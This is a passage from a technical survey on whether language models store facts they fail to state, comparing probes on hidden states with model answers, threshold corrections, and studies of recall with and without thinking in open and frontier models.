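| Model's answers | 62.8 |
| Model's answers, threshold moved so that half are "Yes" | 67.2 |
| Probe without labels | 71.2 |
| Probe with labels | 83.7 |

The probe trained without labels beat the balanced answers by 4 points. Moving the threshold had already gained 4.4 points without access to hidden states. The balanced answers are the fairer comparison because step 2 also removes any constant preference for "Yes" from the probe's input.

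Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's balanced accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe can read information in the hidden states that the model's output does not reflect. It is weaker evidence that the model was imitating errors, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

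*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examines individual cases where labelled probes and the model's answers disagree. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the probe was more accurate than the model's answers by 0.7 percentage points on general yes-no questions (62.5% against 61.8%), by 4.5 points on science questions and by 20.6 points on true and false claims in a dataset called CREAK. Outside CREAK, the probe and the model rarely gave high probabilities to opposite answers. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often its answers were right.

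They also finetuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions. The finetuned model beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 points on the general questions. The probe's advantage therefore mostly disappeared when both methods used labelled data.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A yes-no question gives a probe only two options to separate. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85), compared with 75% for the best score based on the model's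 output probabilities and 50% for chance.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This hardly helped on questions that the model usually answered correctly, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions with mostly wrong or evenly split answers. The model could evidently produce the right answer to these questions and encoded something that distinguished it from wrong answers, yet usually gave another answer. But the groups were formed by how often the model was right. Where its usual answer is wrong, picking a different one can only help, so the gains for these groups are weak evidence of how much the probe would help on the average question.

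Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat the output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Burns and colleagues had found better transfer and suggested that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A probe can detect that an answer is wrong without any information about the right one, for instance by detecting that the question is hard. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compare only answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

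*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

An external score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score.

The example question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scores six candidate answers in three ways. The first score is the probability that the model writes the answer. The second, P(True), comes from showing the model the answer and asking whether it is correct. The third comes from a linear probe.

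| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and a tie counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly even though it scores every candidate below 0.5. As a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5, it would reject both right answers.

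Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the right answer from Wikidata if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the tested model had answered correctly, each paired with one right and one wrong answer.

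The probe had the highest *K* for every model and every relation. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing it.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. These included 9% of all questions for which the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one once it was supplied. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as an answer that the model knows perfectly but practically never generates. This fits what Elhelo and colleagues found without probes, that a model can recognise a fact it fails to generate.

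Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% for the model's usual answer to 23.7%. Adding the missing right answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Without those additions, Gemma gained only 1 point from the probe (22.7% to 23.7%) despite having the largest gap in *K*, so a large improvement in ranking pairs can leave the accuracy of the top answer almost unchanged.

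### Little hidden knowledge on multiple-choice fact tests

Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, so the model does not have to generate it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. One predicts the right option, and the other predicts the option the model will choose. They call the disagreement between the first probe and the model the knowledge-prediction gap.

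The gap between the probe and the model's answers depended on the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probe for the right option beat the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B by 21.3 points and those of Llama 3.1 8B by 19.6. On tests of reasoning it led by 2.5 to 5.5 points. On four of the five tests of knowledge, including science questions from school exams, the difference was between −0.6 and +0.2 points, and on the fifth, in the humanities, the probe led by about 3. So on most ordinary factual questions with listed options, the probe did little or no better than the model's answers.

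Park and colleagues then changed the hidden states so that the model's choice would follow the first probe. Leaving out constant terms, with the weights of the two probes in *W*_know and *W*_pred, the change is

*h*′ = *h* + *W*_pred (*W*_predᵀ *W*_pred)⁻¹ (*W*_knowᵀ *h* − *W*_predᵀ *h*)

The KAPPA method changes a hidden state as little as possible to make the prediction probe's reading match the knowledge probe's reading of the original state. For example, if a hidden state has two numbers, and the prediction probe reads the first and the knowledge probe reads the second, KAPPA changes (−1, 2) to (2, 2). The table shows accuracy (%) after applying KAPPA in six layers.

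| Model and test | Model's answers | After realignment | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Llama, age stereotypes | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen, age stereotypes | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

The realignment does more than add to the logits of the option letters. In the layers it changed, the prediction probe's directions were 65 to 70 degrees from the directions that set those logits. It also raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA questions without options from 41.7% to 44.2%, though it slightly lowered accuracy on arithmetic without options.

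These gains show that later layers respond to the direction that Park and colleagues changed. They are weaker evidence that the model had the answer in a usable form, because KAPPA writes the prediction of a probe trained on right answers into the hidden state. The probe may also have learned something about the test. The right option is "undetermined" in about half of the questions on stereotypes. Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51%. Raising its score by a fixed amount might produce part of the gain, but Park and colleagues compared KAPPA only with two other methods of steering a model's output.

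### A good ranking behind a bad threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli measures how much a fixed correction of this kind can recover. They gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model from the sixth explanation, answered "YES" to all 1,200.

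A linear probe ranked the same conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not been trained on. But the model's own margin, its logit for "YES" minus its logit for "NO", already ranked them with an AUC of 0.887. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, and here it always was, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations.

Six invented margins show how a constant offset can hide a good ranking:

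| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 3 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.1 | YES | 2.1 | YES |
| Valid | 4.2 | YES | 1.2 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.6 | YES | 0.6 | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | −0.5 | NO |
| Invalid | 1.9 | YES | −1.1 | NO |

The original answers are right in three of six cases, no better than chance. But when each valid conclusion is paired with each invalid one, the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, an AUC of 0.89. Subtracting 3 from every margin changes none of these comparisons and makes five of the six answers right.

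Villuri and colleagues fitted one such number, about 2.93, on 29 of their 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the AUC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

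The offset depends heavily on the wording, so a threshold fitted to one phrasing worked only partly on another. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, answer accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the options were arbitrary letters, no threshold helped, because the larger models sometimes reversed the letters. In one case, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

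### Three kinds of failure

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance:

- **Miscalibration:** the margin ranks well, but an offset puts every item on the same side of the threshold. One number can repair this.
- **Misalignment:** a probe ranks well but the margin does not, because the output layer reads a direction that misses the information. Repair requires access to the hidden states.
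- **Absence:** neither the margin nor a probe ranks well, so a linear probe has nothing to recover.

The 0.6B model's failure was mostly miscalibration, with a little misalignment, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. Both problems nearly vanished in larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers (% right) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice of YES or NO (% right) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
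| Forced choice, fitted threshold (% right) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could write freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". A probe still gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong.

These probes partly detect how plausible a conclusion sounds. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the 0.6B model still had an AUC of 0.817. They therefore built a second task in which the conclusion alone doesn't reveal the answer. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a statement about its final position. Every false position is the correct final position for another path of the same length. A probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

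The 0.6B model again answered "YES" every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to the 0.5 expected if the knowledge were absent. With two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. This suggests that a bad threshold doesn't explain all hidden knowledge, because on the short paths the probe picked up much that the margin missed, and moving the threshold can't help much when the margin's AUC is only 0.587.

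### Scores that collapse onto one answer

Three possible answers require two offsets instead of one. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, tested Qwen3.5 models on logic puzzles whose conclusions are true, false or unknown. The score of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The 9B model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar vocabulary. For one puzzle whose right answer is "true", the scores were:

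| Answer | Score | Offset | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |
| true | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
| false | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |

The offsets are the same for every puzzle. Yan and colleagues chose them using other puzzles, without looking at the right answers, so that the model would give each answer a third of the time. As few as 25 puzzles were enough. The next table compares accuracy (%) on the puzzles with unfamiliar vocabulary.

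| Model | Original scores | With offsets | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3 | 38.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3 | 57.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3 | 60.2 | 83.0 |

The offsets closed about 54% of the gap to the probe for the two larger models and 15% for the smallest. They also helped Llama 3.1 8B and a small OLMo model on a similar test, but not two Pythia models. Getting the proportions of the three answers right does not explain the gains, because when Yan and colleagues shuffled the larger Qwen models' corrected answers among the puzzles on that test, which kept the proportions the same, accuracy fell by about 30 points.

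Some information was already missing from the 9B model's logits at the position where the answer begins. Using them to choose among the three answers gave 57.4% accuracy, far below the probe's. Adding up the probabilities of the whole answer string then reduced accuracy to chance. The method also requires knowing how common each answer is. All of these test sets had equal numbers of each answer, but sets of real questions rarely do.

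Logits can also hold information unrelated to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether an object was present. A linear probe given enough of the output logits could also read properties of the object that the question had not mentioned, such as its material. Finding an answer in the logits therefore doesn't show that the model was close to giving it.

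### What the text of an answer gives away

When a model writes an answer, a probe on its hidden states may detect little more than a person could see in the text. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, then predicted which were correct. For the 4B model under strict marking, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the model's hidden states. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, which made them easy to identify from the text.

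When answers were marked by keyword overlap with the expected answer, probes did well partly because overlap depends on surface features of the text. A control task with random labels, like Hewitt and Liang's, would not reveal this, because these features do predict which answers are marked correct.

A probe can also rely on information in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using a baseline with only features of the prompt, including the type of question. Adding hidden states raised accuracy by 2.4 points, which is within the variation between parts of the data. The baseline is hard to beat because the question types differ greatly in difficulty, but a probe might also be detecting that difficulty instead of the fact.

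*Inside-Out* compares answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain the probe's success. The text of the answers could still help the probe. The right answers in its training data all matched the Wikidata entry exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. In the test, the right answers that the model had never produced also came from Wikidata. The probe might therefore have learned in part what a Wikidata entry looks like. Names of people and companies offer fewer such clues than half-finished sentences, so the effect may be small. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer would show whether the wording helped, but Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe only with the model's own probabilities.

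### Whether a threshold explains Inside-Out

A constant offset cannot produce the gap in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues compute P(True) from only two logits, one for the letter that means "correct" and one for the letter that means "incorrect". With *m* as the difference between them,

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

P(True) rises with the margin *m*, so both rank answers in the same order. Adding the same number to every margin leaves that order unchanged, and *K* depends only on the order. A better threshold therefore could not raise the external score's *K*, and the probe's *K* was still higher for all three models.

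An offset that differs between answers could change their order. The probability of writing an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to penalise longer names. That may be one reason why "Volvo Buses" scored so much lower than "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues also tested a version that corrects for length, but it did worse in this example (2/8). A length penalty also would not explain why the probe beat P(True), which has the model judge answers rather than write them.

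*Inside-Out* is a case of misalignment by Villuri and colleagues' diagnosis, if the probe is not relying on clues in the text. Their own 8B model showed almost no misalignment, with a difference of 0.008 between probe and margin. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while a question about a little-known author depends on a fact that the model may have stored weakly. The margin in *Inside-Out* also comes from one fixed prompt without examples, whereas the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers. Villuri and colleagues found that four examples mostly moved the threshold and barely improved the ranking, but this may not hold for rare facts.

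### Classifiers that learn their own threshold

Finetuning removes a constant offset almost automatically. A two-way classifier computes a margin *m* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and the usual training loss changes *b* in proportion to

Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability of "yes" for example *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. If the classifier says "yes" to everything with near certainty and half of the labels are "no", the average difference is about 0.5, and training keeps lowering *b*. It stops only when the average probability of "yes" matches the share of "yes" labels. A finetuned classifier can therefore still use the wrong feature, but it should not answer "yes" to everything on examples like its training data.

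A probe gets the same benefit because it learns its own constant term from labels. Some of its advantage over a model that only reads a prompt comes from that term, which helps explain why finetuning GPT2-XL removed most of the probe's lead.

An offset can return under distribution shift. On HANS, BERT labelled most pairs with overlapping words as entailment, whether or not the label was correct. Its margin may still have been higher for true entailments, and if so, a new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. We could check this with the AUC of the margins, but not with the accuracy figures McCoy and colleagues report.

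In Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking task, the finetuned model scores many sentences for the same question, so adding a constant to every score changes neither the loss nor which sentence ranks first. A constant offset therefore can't explain the 22% of known facts that BERT failed to use. The model could still score certain sentences higher regardless of the question, such as those that name a common university. Scoring each sentence with many unrelated questions and subtracting that average from its original score would test for this without access to the hidden states.

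## Encoding and recall in frontier models

Outsiders cannot use activation probes on commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 because they cannot read the models' hidden states, so they can only vary the question. If a model supplies a fact in one context but not in another, it probably holds the fact but does not recall it in the second context. Such studies do not finetune the model, so they do not measure the utilization gap. They also cannot show whether earlier finetuning caused a failure, because developers finetune these models before release and rarely publish the original versions.

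### Ten questions about each fact

The most detailed study is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model encodes this fact. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia text, which stops just before Paterson's name. In the other, it reads the same passage with a question about the bassist in place of the last sentence. Four more questions omit the passage and test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist's name, each in different words, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions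 of those four.

Each model answered every question eight times. It passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A model encodes a fact if, without thinking, it passes at least one of the two questions with the passage. It knows the fact if it passes all four questions without the passage.

Suppose a model completes the passage with Paterson's name. If it also passes the four questions without thinking, the fact counts as direct recall. If it fails to name the band without thinking but succeeds after thinking, the fact counts as recall with thinking. If it fails even after thinking, the fact counts as a recall failure. If the model cannot complete the passage, the fact counts as an encoding failure, unless thinking still leads the model to the right answers, which Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding. The table gives the percentage of facts in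 each of these five profiles.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

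Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Thinking recovered 58% of the encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to recall, and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40 to 65% of such facts.

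GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded fewer facts and recalled fewer of them, so a later release does not always encode or recall more. Developers have since replaced these models, and no study appears to have repeated the test on their successors.

In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves what a model stores but not necessarily what it can access. But a model that encodes more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. As a share of the encoded facts, direct recall rose from 6% at 1 billion weights to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. By that measure, larger Gemma models were better at recall too. Kazemnejad and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of recalled facts their finetuned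 models could use stayed near 75% as the models grew.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues argue that recall depends on how closely a question matches the text the model learned the fact from. They compared facts from the 20% of pages with the fewest views and the 20% with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training text, but the pattern fits the experiments with invented biographies, in which models could answer questions about people whose biographies came in many forms.

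The language of the question may matter in the same way. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, tested open models on 938 questions about Korean culture. They report that when the language of the question changes, models sometimes fail to express a fact they hold, and that thinking reduces this problem.

Reversed questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, consistent with the reversal curse. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were about as easy as the original ones, and easier for nine models. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode the link in both directions and fail only at retrieving it.

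The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. When the options include "Love and Money", a model can start from the band's name and recall its bassist, in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, then do the same for the other options and choose the one that fits. Recognising the right answer therefore doesn't require a stored link from Paterson to the band. Thinking may help in a similar way, since Chaudhry and colleagues found that a thinking model answered reversed questions by proposing names and checking them. For GPT-5, thinking narrowed the difference between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

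### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of the others. This difference would produce a gap between encoded and known facts even if all six questions were equally hard. In the invented example below, a model has a 95% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 88% chance for each question about a rare fact, with each result independent of the others.

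| Facts | Passes each question (%) | Encoded: at least one of two (%) | Known: all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 95 | 99.8 | 81.5 |
| Rare | 88 | 98.6 | 60.0 |

In this example, the difference between popular and rare facts is about 1 point for encoding and 21 points for knowledge, even though the passage makes no question easier. Gemini 3 Pro's real figures are similar. The example exaggerates the effect because real results are not independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another. Still, it shows that a small encoding gap and a large recall gap are weak evidence that rarity affects recall more than storage.

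GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for 35% of the facts it had encoded. The figure falls to 17% if only the two questions in the original direction count, so for about half of those facts it failed only the reversed questions.

Calderon and colleagues checked several other choices:

- **The pass mark:** when they raised it from more than half of the answers to more than 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. At every pass mark they tried, models knew more than 10% of the facts only with thinking.
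- **The grader:** Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160.
- **The wording:** in 104 comparisons between formal and natural phrasings, they found no significant difference in success.
- **The choice of facts:** reversed questions remained harder when they included facts that the models had not encoded.

None of these checks removes the asymmetry between one success and four. Equal success rates for two phrasings don't show that a model passes both for the same facts. Comparing one completion with one direct question would be fairer. The results for thinking and direction are more reliable because each compares the same number of questions on both sides.

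### Clues in the original passage

The passage may also help a model work out an answer it has not stored. The median passage is 100 words, and the one about Love and Money names the other three founders and the band they came from. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess, and they did not allow thinking in this test. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so most answers are not obvious from the passage. A stronger model could still infer more from the same clues. Testing models on events from after their training would show how many answers they can infer from the passage alone.

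Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller clue and tried to separate recall from guessing. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. Outside the three weakest models, the share stayed between 40 and 50%, including in the models with 70 and 72 billion weights. Larger models made fewer errors, but the clue fixed about the same proportion of them.

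Giving a model the first token of an answer can make the answer easier to guess. If the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, "P" suggests Paris even to someone who does not know the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore paired each correct first token with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability, such as "L" for London. They used only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's likely candidates. If the first token only narrowed the options, a model should be equally confident after either token. The four models were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%.

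This is evidence that the models had some information about the right answer, but not strong evidence for any single fact, because the wrong start led to the more confident answer in at least a third of cases. The passages in WikiProfile have no such control, so the estimate that 95 to 98% of facts are encoded is probably somewhat too high.

The figure also depends on which facts the benchmark contains. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) links whether a model knows a fact to how many training documents state it, and its hardest questions cover facts that only the largest models have learned. The strongest models may have encoded almost all the facts in WikiProfile and still lack many rarer ones.

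### Why thinking brings facts back

Thinking made models trained to think give the right answer to WikiProfile questions more consistently, even though each question needs only one fact. Calderon and colleagues therefore largely rule out the possibility that thinking helps these models only by producing more varied answers, some of them right by luck. Prompting the Gemma models, which had no such training, to reason step by step raised the chance of at least one right answer but lowered consistency.

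A model might also use thinking to infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because thinking recovered under 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, compared with 40 to 65% of the facts it had encoded. For the strongest models, the lower figure is based on very few facts (about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro). Facts that a model has not encoded may also be harder to infer, because the model may know less about the subject.

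In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what thinking contributes. They used models in which thinking can be turned on or off, and two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Thinking raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers was right, and the gain often grew with the number of answers, so thinking brought out answers that the model almost never gave without it. Questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning did not benefit more than simple ones.

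Thinking helps partly because it gives the model more computation before it answers. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original text, still gave higher accuracy than no thinking. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain the whole benefit. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to fall.

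The facts that a model writes down while thinking also help it recall the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model again named the right king, but it named the seventh when given filler of the same length instead. Across the two datasets, adding such lists of facts to the prompt recovered most of the gain from thinking when the model had many attempts.

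It is less clear how much the content of the thinking matters when the model answers only once. In a later part of the study, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, only slightly above the 26.2% and 55.4% for filler. WikiProfile's passages also put related facts before the answer, so they may help for the same reason that thinking does.

Models can also recall false facts that lead them to wrong answers. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was right, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

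Training can improve a model's recall whether or not it thinks before answering. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason do not recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve their recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on open models that answered without thinking, and tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. Ordinary finetuning on correct answers slightly lowered both scores.

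The original models could usually produce the same right answers within 256 attempts, which suggests that the training mostly made existing facts easier to recall. The training did not help on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely been right before. Some of the gain may also come from learning what kind of answer the questions call for. Still, Yang and colleagues show that finetuning that rewards a model's own right answers can narrow the gap between what the model stores and what it recalls.

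### Questions that need a whole set of facts

A model may recall individual facts and still fail when a question depends on many of them. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions that each require a model to recall a complete set, such as the 88 official constellations, and then sort, count or compare its members. Guessing would score 10 to 12.5%.

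They also asked 11 open models to list the sets. Models that listed the sets well did not always answer the questions well. Mistral Small 24B had an F1 score of 33.3 on the lists but answered 19.9% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.2 and answered 44.2% correctly. Across all models and questions, the correlation between listing and answering was 0.002. This figure may understate the connection, because answers in the wrong format counted as errors and some models may have made more formatting errors than others.

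Changing the prompt gives clearer evidence:

| What the prompt adds | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 |
| A request to list the relevant items first | 33.3 |
| The complete set | 33.9 |
| A request to reason step by step | 34.1 |
| Both requests | 34.4 |
| The complete set and a request to reason step by step | 46.8 |

Supplying the facts hardly helped unless the model also reasoned in writing, and written reasoning hardly helped when the model had to recall the set itself. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could compare two people's majors only after writing them down. Even with both the supplied facts and written reasoning, the models got more than half of the questions wrong, so much of the difficulty lies in applying facts they have already been given.

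Gemini 3 Flash did better, scoring 65.2% when it reasoned step by step without the set. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of its errors and attributed 42 to missing facts, 38 to mistakes in applying facts and 17 to a failure to recognise what the question required. The same model had encoded 97% of the facts in WikiProfile. A set in *KnowledgeBerg* has 18 members on average, and a model that recalled each member independently with 97% probability would recall all 18 only 58% of the time.

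## What a correct probe shows about what a model knows

When an activation probe reads "Harvard" from a model's hidden states at Obama's name, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows where Obama studied. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. A probe can read the answer from the hidden states.
2. The answer comes from the model's weights, not from the input or the probe's own training.
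3. The model's own later layers could use the answer.
4. Information that a model has available but does not use counts as knowledge.

Experiments can test the first three. The last is partly a question of what "knowing" means.

### Information that the input already holds

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that hidden states cannot tell us more about a label than the input does. The argument uses Shannon's measure of information. For a label *T* and hidden states *R*,

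I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

Here H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states are known. If the label is one of four equally common universities, H(*T*) is 2 bits, and hidden states that determine the label carry 2 bits of information about it.

A trained model computes its hidden states from the input sentence alone, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. The paper also argues that no information is lost. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same hidden states, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The hidden states and the sentence therefore carry the same amount of information about any label.

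For facts, this makes the first two premises look trivial. If each person in the data attended one university, the name "Barack Obama" determines the answer, so it carries the full 2 bits. The hidden states of a network with random weights carry them too, as long as the network gives every name a different vector. On this view, a probe that finds the answer is also no different from one that learns the task. The paper accepts this and recommends using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

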